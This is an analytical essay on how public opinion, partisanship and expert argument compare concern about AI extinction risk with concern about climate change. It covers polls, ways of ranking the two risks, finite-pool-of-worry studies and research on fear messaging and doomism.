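The party averages tell us little about how closely opinions on climate and AI risk are related, as the following example shows. It assumes equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, with 69% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans calling climate policy very important, and 53% and 29% calling AI risks very serious. The last column gives the correlation between the two opinions, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly.

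| Assumption | Democrats who hold both opinions | Republicans who hold both opinions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| As little overlap as possible | 22% | 0% | −0.36 |
| No link between the opinions within either party | 37% | 8% | 0.10 |
| As much overlap as possible | 53% | 28% | 0.84 |

All three rows fit the polls exactly. The middle row shows that party alone would make a person's opinion on climate policy only a weak predictor of their opinion on AI, even with gaps of 41 and 24 points. If the true correlation is much higher than 0.10, something besides party must connect the two opinions.

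Testing whether opinions on AI risk follow climate opinions requires a survey that asked the same people about both. YouGov's smaller poll of April 2023 asked 1,000 people about AI and eight other possible causes of human extinction, including climate change. Of these people, 46% were concerned about AI and 52% about climate change. YouGov's article doesn't give the share concerned about both, but its other figures narrow the range. Because 17% were not concerned about any of the nine causes, at most 83% were concerned about AI or climate change, so at least 15% were concerned about both (46 + 52 − 83). At most 46% could have been concerned about both, and if the two worries were unrelated, the share would be about 24%. The correlation could be anywhere between −0.36 and 0.89.

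YouGov could calculate the actual figure from the individual answers in minutes, but no pollster seems to have published one for that survey or a later one.

A positive correlation also would not prove that people carry over their attitude from climate to AI. One in ten people in the 2023 poll were concerned about all nine causes, including an alien invasion, so some people worry a lot. Young adults were about twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI ending humanity, and the age difference on climate change was about as large. Either anxiety or age could produce the correlation, so researchers would have to compare people of the same age, party and general level of anxiety.

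Party may also be a poor predictor of how much a person worries about AI. In a survey by Clearer Thinking, which studies psychology and decision-making, political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, though conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. A model using demographic traits explained only 8% of the variation in concern.

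### Why did the parties move apart?

Four explanations are plausible: the Trump administration's support for AI, changing views of AI companies, anger about data centers, and warnings that sound like climate campaigning. Looking at which party's opinions changed, and when, helps in judging between them.

| Opinion | Period | Change among Democrats | Change among Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 to June 2025 | +5 | −9 |
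| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | 2024 to February 2026 | +20 | −9 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly | 2024 to February 2026 | +6 | −7 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (liberals and conservatives) | 2023 to September 2026 | +19 | −1 |
| AI is moving too fast (two different pollsters) | June to September 2026 | +5 | −12 |

The second and third rows come from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats felt that way.

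Part of this is ordinary partisanship, since people tend to trust a government run by their own side. Anderson and Bishop report the same pattern from March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, when 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Changes in who runs the government explain the third row less easily, because neither party runs the AI companies. The difference between the parties in distrust of those companies grew from one point to 12 over the same two years.

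Trump's return to office is the obvious event in that period. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day and announced a huge data center project with OpenAI's Sam Altman on his second. This gave Republicans a reason to view the industry more favorably and Democrats a reason to distrust it.

The reputations of individual companies support this explanation. In the Axios Harris Poll, which ranks the reputations of 100 well-known companies, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Washington Times, 2026). Nvidia and Meta also gained among Republicans relative to Democrats. Anthropic, which entered the ranking in 2026, had a gap of only one point. Earlier that year, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after it refused to let the military use them for fully autonomous weapons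 or mass surveillance of Americans.

If Democrats had turned against AI in general, Anthropic should have suffered as much as OpenAI did. The difference suggests that people judge the companies partly by how they get on with Trump. Anthropic is only one company, though, with no earlier score for comparison, and many people may know little about it. Still, views of the companies look more like a result of the administration's position than a separate cause.

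The timing makes data centers a poor explanation for the partisan divide on AI, because opposition to them grew in 2026 while the parties had moved no further apart on AI by July. The Annenberg researchers interviewed the same 1,241 people in February–March and June–July of that year. Opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49% to 61%, with increases in both parties. Over the same period, the partisan gap on whether government had done too little about AI went from 24 points to 22, and the gap on AI's overall effect went from seven to five.

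Climate-style messaging doesn't seem to explain why liberals are now more worried than conservatives about extinction from AI. Hassabis was already comparing AI to the climate crisis in 2023, when the two groups were equally worried. If such comparisons had put conservatives off, their concern should have fallen, but it was 45% in 2023 and 44% in September 2026. The gap opened because liberals became more worried. Conservatives might have become more worried too if warnings about AI had sounded less like warnings about the climate. Polls can't rule that out, but they offer no evidence for it.

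Trump tied AI fears to global warming in posts on 14 September. The share of Republicans who thought AI was moving too fast was 12 points lower after the posts than in June, as one would expect if they had followed his cue. But Jacob Coxon's resignation post and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown came in the same month, during an election campaign. Even if Trump's posts did change Republicans' minds, a poll couldn't show whether the mention of climate helped or whether it was enough for the president to take a side.

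In a poll in early June, YouGov asked people about two statements from Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI without naming the source. People who liked the pope and people who disliked him agreed with the statements at similar rates. This small finding suggests that who makes a statement about AI may matter more than its content, but the poll can't show that the pope's name would have divided people because it had no second group who saw his name.

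The timing therefore best supports the administration's embrace of AI as the explanation. Republicans and Democrats were already moving in opposite directions by February 2026, seven months before Trump's posts, and the sharpest change was in how much they trusted the government he runs. His support can't explain everything, since Democratic concern in Pew's surveys rose from 31% to 46% between 2021 and 2023, while Biden was president. Another round of interviews with the Annenberg panel could show whether the same Republicans who were worried in July had stopped worrying by the winter.

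### Outside the United States

If Trump is the main cause, countries without a leader like him should show less division over AI. Some evidence exists from other countries, but most of it is about jobs or companies.

*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. The researchers asked how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, then statistically sorted respondents into four groups by their beliefs. Those who expected AI to replace workers favoured regulation or outright bans to save jobs, while the optimists preferred retraining and help for people changing careers. These beliefs matched people's existing political preferences, and the researchers warned that politicians could easily exploit the division. The sample included Canadians,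 so the pattern may not be purely American. But extinction, unlike jobs, doesn't fit neatly into old arguments over markets and unions.

The experiment by Battiston and colleagues, in which political statements brought opinions closer together, is more encouraging, since it included Germany and Italy.

YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found that public worry in Britain rose in September 2026, after the same week of warnings. Distrust of the industry is also common there. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants. These figures show that people can become alarmed about AI without an American election under way, but they cover the public as a whole, so they don't show whether opinion differs by party.

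A breakdown by party would be especially useful in Britain, where Reform UK wants to scrap the net zero target. If Reform voters were much less worried about AI than Labour voters, Trump probably couldn't be the whole explanation, and attitudes to climate change would become a more likely explanation.

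## What happens when AI risk is ranked above or below climate change?

People who compare AI risk to climate change often say which is worse. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told Reuters that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change, according to Fortune (2023). He said he did not want to devalue climate change, which he also called a huge risk. But he thought the remedy for warming was obvious ("just stop burning carbon"), while for AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". A few months later, Hassabis described the two dangers as equally serious.

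### Reasons for putting AI first

Most people who put AI first do so because it moves faster. One weekend in September 2026, Hopkins called AI a bigger priority than climate change, but by Tuesday he had conceded that this was too broad. He did not want climate change to be treated as secondary. He argued instead that people who debate which danger is bigger are comparing magnitudes "when the real difference is TIME", and that decisions about AI in the next few years could affect how societies handle everything else, including the climate.

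Even some climate campaigners accept this argument. *A runaway AI tech crisis forecasts a grim future for humans*, from the Australian campaign site Vote Climate One, predicts that superintelligent AI will probably determine humanity's future within five years, well before the planet becomes uninhabitable. The forum post *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points* is more cautious. It uses forecasts for a demanding kind of AGI that could pass for human in a two-hour interrogation and assemble a model car with robotic limbs. If such a system is likely to come first, and would be either very dangerous or very useful against warming, the post suggests that it makes sense to prioritize AI safety. If AGI comes late, the worst climate damage could arrive before it.

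The speed of AI development is a good reason to start work on AI now, but not to postpone work on climate. A country that delays its emissions cuts for five years to deal with AI will still have added five years of carbon dioxide to the air.

In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Stéphane Chatonsky (2026), who invests in Australian AI companies, criticizes the response to the two risks more than he compares their size. He lists what the world has built for climate: the IPCC, the Paris Agreement, net-zero commitments, hundreds of billions of dollars to cut emissions, and compulsory financial disclosures for listed Australian companies. For loss of control over AI, he finds a few underfunded safety institutes, some voluntary commitments, and a community of alignment researchers that would fit in one conference hall. He concludes that we take only one of the two risks seriously.

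Chatonsky somewhat exaggerates the contrast. In June 2026 he called for an independent scientific body on AI sponsored by the UN, although the UN's scientific panel on AI had been meeting since March. The United States had also ordered its withdrawal from the IPCC that January. But the difference in money and law that he describes is real, and would still be large if he had counted the panel.

### Reasons for putting climate first

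Bill McKibben has campaigned on climate change since the 1980s and wrote *The End of Nature*, one of the first books on the greenhouse effect for general readers. In his newsletter *A human environmentalism* (6 October 2026), he calls the greenhouse effect "by far the biggest threat" the world has faced, then spends the rest of the piece on AI.

McKibben reports that serious people, many of whom work at frontier labs or recently left them, are convinced that AI has a non-trivial chance of killing most or all of humanity within months or years. He does not try to estimate the odds, but he thinks any realistic threat of billions of deaths is a good reason to "pull the plug", as far as anyone still can. He also worries about pollution from data centers and lost jobs. His main objection, which would apply even if AI were perfectly safe, is to what he calls AI's attack on meaning, or its effect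 on what it is to be human.

Margi Prideaux, another environmental writer, is much less patient with the attention AI gets. *The Catastrophe We Prefer to Imagine* (Prideaux, 2026) describes a monthly community gathering after floods in Nepal. A few people had been calling friends in the region and getting no answer, while others stood around a phone, excitedly discussing a meme that gave AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. Prideaux asks whether people are "being distracted by a scarecrow while an inferno devours the field".

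Prideaux traced the meme to the Delphi study of 272 experts, which had not estimated the chance of extinction. The study set its threshold for a catastrophe at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. She finds it galling that this threshold sounds apocalyptic when people apply it to AI, while they treat equal or greater harm from warming as a problem still under debate.

Prideaux's own figures mostly support her. She cites climate losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, which exceed the study's financial threshold. She also cites 96,893 deaths in one year from one kind of climate harm. Five such years would bring about 484,000 deaths, nearly half the study's threshold for deaths, before counting any other kind of harm. By the study's definition, climate change is already a catastrophe. But the definition sets a low bar, and the fact that climate change meets it has no bearing on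 whether AI could do something far worse. Prideaux accepts that the extinction risk exists and says the thought of it turns her stomach.

Prideaux and Chatonsky each think the world is neglecting the danger they care about more. They can both be right, because he measures attention by treaties and budgets, and she measures it by conversations and headlines.

Hattiangadi and colleagues go further than either McKibben or Prideaux and put the chance of an AI apocalypse close to zero. They are answering a paper in which Alan Chan and others, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, observe that AI already does much of the work of AI research and predict full automation by 2028. Hattiangadi and colleagues reply that progress could stall without better hardware, better data or a breakthrough in cognitive science. Because nobody has a roadmap to AGI, they consider it baseless to expect that companies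 will soon build it, and they call any rational estimate of the chance of doom "minuscule".

If nobody knows what AGI requires, nobody knows that it is far away. Hattiangadi and colleagues call the claim that AGI is close "highly uncertain", but that uncertainty is a reason to doubt a tiny estimate as well as a high one. Their case for worrying about climate change is stronger. They cite a UN report that projects up to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and that projection doesn't depend on any forecast of AGI.

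### What a ranking measures

These writers disagree partly because they rank the dangers by different measures. Either danger can come first, depending on the measure.

| Measure | Which ranks higher | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of serious harm | Climate change | It is already killing people and destroying property |
| Severity of the worst case | AI | Extinction or a permanent loss of human control |
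| Speed | AI | Its abilities change within months, and the climate over decades |
| Neglect | AI | It has far less money, law and research behind it |
| What action can achieve | Climate change | Cutting emissions reliably limits warming, and nobody has an equally reliable method for AI |

Chatonsky calls climate change the stronger known risk and AI the uncertain one that could outweigh it. He recommends acting on both, and treats action on AI as a bet on preventing the worst irreversible outcome.

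Multiplying probability by severity gives an expected number of deaths, but the result depends almost entirely on the probability assigned to an AI disaster. Suppose climate change kills a million people a year for the next 75 years, 75 million in total. An AI disaster that killed all eight billion people would have the same expected toll if its probability were a little under 1%. At 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the expected toll would be 400 million, over five times as high. (The survey question also covered a permanent loss of human power, so not all of the 5% means deaths.) At 0.01%, which is one way to read "minuscule", it would be 800,000, about a hundredth of the climate figure. Two people who disagree only about that probability can therefore rank the dangers in opposite orders, and no existing measurement would settle the disagreement.

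*Big bang, low bar* defends taking the smaller probabilities seriously, in reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Its title refers to the principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This principle is sound, and it answers people who dismiss human extinction from AI only because it is hypothetical. But it only sets a threshold for paying attention to a danger, and a danger that meets the threshold may still rank below climate change.

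The size of a risk also doesn't determine where the next dollar or campaigner should go. If Chatonsky is right about the conference hall, a hundred more researchers would noticeably enlarge the AI alignment field, while climate science would hardly notice them, which favors AI. But if Hinton is right that nobody knows what to do, those researchers might achieve nothing, whereas another wind farm certainly replaces some coal. Hinton treats the lack of a remedy as a reason for urgency, since somebody has to find one, but a cautious donor could see it as a reason to fund climate work.

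### How the public ranks them

In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about each of nine possible causes of human extinction. In August 2025, it gave 1,128 Americans a longer list and let them choose up to three as the most likely.

| Cause of extinction | Very or somewhat concerned, April 2023 | Chose it as a likely cause, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 55% |
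| Climate change | 52% | 34% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 26% |
| Asteroid | 37% | 22% |
| AI | 46% | 16% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 2% |

AI came fifth both times, though the 2025 list left out world war, which had tied with nuclear weapons for first in 2023. AI was only six points behind climate change in 2023, but in 2025 fewer than half as many people chose AI as chose climate change. This doesn't show that people had stopped worrying about AI, because someone who worried about five dangers could report concern about all five in 2023 but could choose only three in 2025.

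Even within the 2023 poll, the ranking changed with the question. When YouGov asked how likely each cause was to end humanity, an act of God rose from sixth to third with 62%, and AI fell to seventh with 44%. Among people who often used AI tools, 63% were concerned about extinction from AI, compared with 37% of people who never used them.

Another result from 2023 is a reason not to read too much into any of these percentages. Before showing the list, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the human race ending from any cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Minutes later, 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would end it. Anyone concerned about extinction from nuclear weapons should also be concerned about extinction from any cause, so naming a danger must make people more concerned about it. YouGov calls this the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific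 event more likely than a general one that includes it.

National rankings also combine the very different rankings of Democrats and Republicans. In August 2025, 56% of Democrats chose climate change and 12% chose AI. Among Republicans, 12% chose climate change and 18% chose AI, although a six-point difference among 286 people could be due to chance.

A newer YouGov poll, from December 2025, asked Americans about climate change but not AI. A quarter said climate change was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction. More than twice as many expected it to flood cities or seriously damage the world economy, and only 16% expected it to do a large amount of harm to them personally. Most people who worry about climate change are therefore not worrying about extinction, so a list of extinction threats is a poor guide to how much they care about it. All these surveys came before the AI warnings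 of September 2026. Later polls found more worry about AI, but no well-known one has put both dangers on the same list.

### Does worry about one danger reduce worry about the other?

The psychologist Elke Weber developed the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which is that when people worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. If it is right, every successful warning about AI reduces support for the climate movement.

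*Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (2026) sets out two rival hypotheses about how people respond to several dangers. According to "affect generalization", a person alarmed about one danger becomes more alarmed about others. According to "rational prioritization", people weigh the dangers and deliberately rank the less pressing ones lower. Someone who prioritizes this way might worry about the climate as much as before but think the government should deal with something else first, so a survey that asked only about worry would miss the change.

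The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test the hypothesis. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents rated it a bigger threat than COVID-19. The survey could not show what respondents would have thought without a pandemic. British concern about climate change was rising in 2019, amid school strikes and Parliament's declaration of a climate emergency, so the pandemic could have cancelled out an increase.

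Other studies found a decline. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (2025), a review of research on young people, cites evidence that worry about climate change, online discussion of it and attention to news about it all decreased during the pandemic, and that worry also falls during wars. It calls the evidence for the hypothesis mixed. Some of the disagreement may come from treating worry, discussion and attention as the same thing. People have limited time to read news and post online, so a pandemic can displace climate change from their conversations without making them less worried about it.

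Wars and pandemics are also unlike a warning about future AI. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025), a study of climate concern in wartime Ukraine, points out that war and climate change differ in how immediate, tangible and personal they are. AI extinction is closer to climate change on all three. If lockdowns and a daily death count barely reduced British concern about the climate, a frightening article about superintelligence is unlikely to reduce it much.

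The most direct evidence on AI comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits, and then said how concerned they were about various harms from AI.

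Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias, which worried them much more anyway. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, that hearing about extinction makes people stop caring about discrimination.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiment is weaker evidence about climate change because it compared two kinds of harm from AI. Reading that AI may kill everyone gives people an obvious reason to distrust it in other ways too, but that reason doesn't apply to climate change, which has a different cause. Participants also read a few headlines once, which is very different from a month in which AI dominates the news. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a few extra questions about climate change.

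### Competition for headlines and budgets

AI can take attention from climate change without making anyone less worried about it, because front-page space and parliamentary time are limited. In October 2026 Chico Harlan wrote about both dangers in The Star and said that AI had "raced to the forefront of the global conversation". Climate journalists helped bring it there. In September Andy Revkin, who has covered global warming for decades, wrote in the newsletter *Sustain What* that readers needed to "dig in" on the AI warnings whatever issue concerned them, including climate change. Heatmap News' *Climate Is Looming Over the AI Existential Risk Conversation* (2026) compared Anthropic's warnings about its own products with the history of the oil company Exxon.

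But climate change had been losing attention for some time, for reasons unrelated to AI. Colman (2026), in *Climate change alarms are flashing. Washington isn't paying attention*, gave three in May: the Trump administration had scrapped climate policies, Democrats were concentrating on energy costs, and environmental groups had gone quiet. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Mapping the Future of Climate Journalism* (2026) calls the wider silence "climate hushing". The share of Republicans who told YouGov that climate change was likely to seriously damage the world economy fell from 48% in May 2025 to 29% in December, nine months before the surge in AI warnings.

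Counting articles could exaggerate how much AI has displaced climate coverage. Nieman Reports' *What Is Happening to Climate Journalism?* finds that climate reporters are writing more and more about data centers, often without mentioning climate change. A researcher who searched for "climate change" would count a story that didn't mention it as AI coverage rather than climate coverage, even if it was about a new gas-fired power station.

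Some critics think the distraction happens among the powerful. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centers and AI weapons while technology executives get rich. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, that influential agendas for governing AI can obscure documented harms, including environmental ones. The paper adds that Hoes and Gilardi's findings don't rule this out, because an experiment on individuals can't show how governments divide money, expertise and regulators' time.

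According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), these critics would have to prove that talk of extinction has some effect, such as more hype and investment in AI, and that this effect draws effort away from present harms. The paper argues that the first step is doubtful because the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the talk of extinction. Such talk could still distract people, according to the paper, if it was very abstract, concerned only future systems and explicitly played down current harms. McKibben's newsletter meets none of these conditions, whereas a speech that told an audience to forget about carbon because superintelligence was coming would meet all three.

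### The effect of the ranking itself

Telling people that AI matters more than climate change may do more harm than just warning them about AI. *Unveiling the global nexus* cites a finding from the pandemic that describing climate change as a secondary issue reduced support for cutting emissions. The competing problem was COVID-19, so the result may not apply to AI. Still, it suggests that people can hear about a second danger without caring less about the first, but may care less if they are told the first can wait.

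Ranking the two risks can also lose AI campaigners support. Rethink Priorities found that some people objected to the 2023 extinction statement because they thought problems like climate change mattered more, even though the statement didn't mention climate change. A campaigner who says outright that AI comes first invites the same objection from everyone who ranks climate change first. Hinton and Hopkins both ended up reassuring people that they still cared about the climate. McKibben never had to, because his readers can rank climate change first and still agree with him about pulling the plug.

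## What do the disputes over climate doomism show about warnings of AI doom?

Doomism is the belief that it is too late to prevent a catastrophe. Critics also use the word for any very dark warning. Climate scientists and journalists have argued for years over whether doomism makes people give up, and people who warn about AI now face the same accusation. The climate dispute has led to a large experiment, and health researchers have studied frightening messages since the 1950s.

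### The article that started the argument

In July 2017 *New York* magazine published "The Uninhabitable Earth", in which the journalist David Wallace-Wells described the famines, wars and plagues that warming could bring without deep cuts in emissions. It soon became the most-read article in the magazine's history. The climate scientist Michael Mann quickly objected to its "doomist framing", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017) reported. Two days later Mann, Hassol and Toles (2017) published a Washington Post op-ed headlined "Doomsday scenarios are as harmful as climate change denial". They wrote that fear "does not motivate" and tends to make people disengage from a problem, doubt it or dismiss it.

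Mann has made the same case ever since. The Harvard Gazette's *Forget 'doomers.' Warming can be stopped, top climate scientist says* (2024) quotes him saying that the science does not justify doomism, which could lead to inaction. In a later op-ed, he added that fossil fuel companies profit when people disengage, whether from despair or denial.

Some of the criticism in 2017 was about accuracy. Science Feedback's *Scientists explain what New York Magazine article on "The Uninhabitable Earth" gets wrong* gave the article a credibility score of −0.7, on a scale from −2 to +2. Reviewers said that Wallace-Wells had overstated how likely melting permafrost was to release a flood of methane, and that he was wrong to say that warming since 1998 had been more than twice as fast as scientists had thought. Mann's criticism would still have applied to an equally frightening article without these errors.

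Wallace-Wells apologized for the errors but defended the tone. "I think alarmism is called for because I am alarmed," he wrote, according to The Outline. In *Fear Factor*, the Sierra Club's defence of the article, he argued more specifically that people mistake the likely warming of 2 to 2.5°C for the worst case, when it is nearer the middle of the range, and so never think about the worse half of the possible outcomes. *Fear Factor* agreed that far more people were too calm about the climate than too alarmed.

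The two sides were partly arguing about different messages. Telling people "this could be terrible" gives them a reason to act, which they lose if they are told "it is too late". Wallace-Wells wrote the first kind of message, since he described what would happen "absent aggressive action". Mann's argument about inaction fits the second kind better. In *Action on climate change faces new threat*, an excerpt from a 2025 book he co-wrote, Mann is concerned with people who really think it is too late.

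It is nearly always wrong to say that it is too late to act on climate change, because 2.5°C of warming would do less damage than 3°C, and 3°C less than 3.5°C. An AI takeover doesn't come in degrees like this, so it could become too late to act on AI risk.

### A doom message in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested a doom message against ten other ways of motivating people. They randomly assigned each of 59,440 participants in 63 countries to one of the 11 messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

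The doom message was close to a direct test of Wallace-Wells's style, because it used a phrase from the opening of his article. It described readers who worried about polar bears and rising seas as "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". Other groups learned that 99% of climate scientists agree about the cause of warming, read about successful campaigns, or wrote a letter for a small child to read in 2055.

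The researchers then asked participants how strongly they believed that climate change was a serious, human-caused threat, how strongly they supported nine policies, such as carbon taxes, and whether they would share a tip about eating less meat and dairy on social media. As a fourth measure, participants could plant up to eight real trees by doing a dull task. For each tree, they had to search a page of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit.

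The doom message was the best of the 11 at getting people to share the tip, raising willingness by 12.1% over the control group. It worked even on people who doubted climate change. Effects on opinions were much smaller. The exercise that made climate change feel closer to home raised belief the most, by 2.3 points out of 100, and the letter to a child raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points.

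But people who read the doom message planted fewer trees than the control group. The message also lowered support for climate policy among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate, though not on average across the whole sample.

The tree result looks like evidence for Mann, and Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that people may have felt that planting a tree was futile against so large a problem. They also suggest that participants may have run out of patience, because the four exercises that reduced tree planting took the longest. One of the four was a cheerful appeal to work together, with nothing frightening in it, which favours the second explanation. However, some of the reductions remained after the researchers adjusted for time.

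The experiment partly supports both sides. The frightening message helped spread information and did not reduce average support for policy, but it did not increase effort, and it put off some of the people campaigners most need to persuade. The experiment did not test doomism in the strict sense, because participants were not told that it was too late.

### Fear works better with a remedy

Health campaigns have used fear for decades to discourage smoking, drunk driving and unsafe sex. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 248 samples, with about 27,000 people in all. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who saw one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message said that the recommended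 action would work or that the reader could carry it out, and 0.21 when it said neither.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear backfired, which contradicts the blanket claim that fear does not motivate people. They also found that very frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones, though that comparison rests on only 21 samples. A campaigner who has already alarmed an audience may therefore gain little by describing the catastrophe in more detail.

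A stricter analysis, *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013), was less favourable to fear. It included only the six studies that varied both the threat and the remedy and then measured what people did. In those studies, a greater threat changed behaviour only when people had good reason to think they could do something about it. Both analyses found that a remedy helps, but they differ on whether fear achieves anything without one.

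"You can do something" combines two claims, that the action works and that you are able to do it. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined them separately across 158 comparisons. A frightening message had more effect if it said the action worked, for example that a vaccine prevents tetanus. Telling people they were able to do it made no detectable difference.

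This finding is encouraging for warnings about AI. No member of the public can make an AI model safe, so these warnings would be unlikely to work if they depended on personal ability. If they depend on the remedy working, they could point to a law or a treaty.

However, the 2022 analysis calls for caution because about 80% of its messages concerned health, where one person can usually carry out the remedy in an afternoon. For the few environmental messages, the effect of fear was close to zero. Bigsby and Albarracín also found little research on messages saying that a remedy does not work, which are the nearest equivalent of "it is too late". Researchers have probably avoided testing such messages because they consider it unethical to discourage people from protecting themselves.

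### Two kinds of AI doomer

In climate debates, "doomer" usually means someone who has given up, but in AI debates the word also covers people who are trying to prevent the disaster they warn about. Nate Soares, who spoke at the Harvard event, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and wants governments to stop anyone from building superhuman AI. The book's title is a conditional warning, like Wallace-Wells's article. When David Sacks complained of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", he was attacking people who lobby for regulation, which they would not do if they thought it was too late to help.

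AFP's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) shows how easily warnings of danger are confused with claims that it is too late to act. The article reports that Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, said the people building AI thought it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. It then says a research engineer who left Google DeepMind in July made "similar comments", that it might already be "too late to avoid" humanity's eradication. But Coxon's statement is a reason to act quickly, while the engineer's, if true, is a reason not to act at all.

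The article reports that members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which assesses the evidence for governments, raised different objections to such talk at an event in New York on 21 September. Joelle Barral, also an executive at Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, one of the panel's co-chairs, complained that people either predict killer robots and universal death or say that AI risk hardly matters, when the truth is more complicated. Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, wanted scientists to separate what they know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate". He pointed out that if one side shouts, the other can shout too.

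Barral's remark is the closest to Mann's position in 2017, and the research on fear only partly supports it. She also works for a frontier developer, which has a commercial interest in keeping the public calm. Bengio called for a rational discussion that included the severity of the risks, rather than for calm, and an honest account of that severity would frighten most people.

That is the best reply to complaints about apocalyptic language. A doctor who finds a dangerous tumour can choose kind words but must not leave the patient thinking it is harmless. If the evidence supports even a 5% chance of human extinction, a warning that alarms nobody has probably misled its readers. But this reply defends frightening people only as far as the evidence goes, and for AI it is hard to establish how far that is. Science Feedback's reviewers could compare Wallace-Wells's claims with measurements of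 methane and temperature. No comparable measurements exist for the chance that AI kills everyone by 2030, so a reviewer could only check whether Coxon had described developers' opinions fairly. Surveys suggest those opinions vary enormously, so "some developers believe" would have been safer wording.

"It might be too late" is harder to defend than "this could be terrible", even for someone who believes it. Trying to prevent extinction wastes some effort in humanity's last years if extinction is already unavoidable, but giving up could allow an extinction that people could have prevented. Someone who is 90% sure that it is too late therefore still has good reason to act on the 10% chance that it isn't, and to tell people about that chance.

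A frightening warning about AI also needs a remedy that works. Anti-smoking campaigners could offer one, since giving up cigarettes certainly reduces the risk of lung cancer, but nobody can honestly promise that mandatory testing or a treaty would prevent an AI takeover. Campaigners can still say that governments have acted together on a global danger before. One message in the 63-country experiment did this, citing the recovery of the ozone layer and successful local protests. It raised belief in climate change, even among sceptics, and support for climate policy, though it did little to change sceptics' views on policy.

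### Why so few voters put AI first

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll that seems to show mass fatalism. The Argument, an online magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. 25% said extinction was likely and did not name AI as a top-two issue.

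Those figures imply that only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two, or roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction. Among the rest, about 5% put AI in their top two, and rounding could explain the difference. Expecting AI to end humanity apparently made voters hardly any more likely to treat it as a priority.

To say voters "don't care" about AI is an overstatement, since a voter could care a lot about it and still put the cost of living and health care first. In January, Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues, but AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. The Argument's poll came before the panic of September, so the 6% figure may be out of date.

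Fatalism is one possible explanation. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) describes "suspicion, mistrust and fatalism" about AI among Americans aged 18 to 34, but the results it leads with don't measure fatalism. In the poll, 27% thought they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI, and 36% trusted neither party to bring down the cost of living. People can be angry about both and still expect a good law to help.

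Another poll suggests that most voters have not given up. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters a week after The Argument's poll, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Even if the other 14% all belonged to the 27% who expected extinction, nearly half of that 27% would still want the switch. This is weak evidence against fatalism, because the institute campaigns for regulation, wanting an off switch takes no effort, and a fatalist might want one without expecting it to work.

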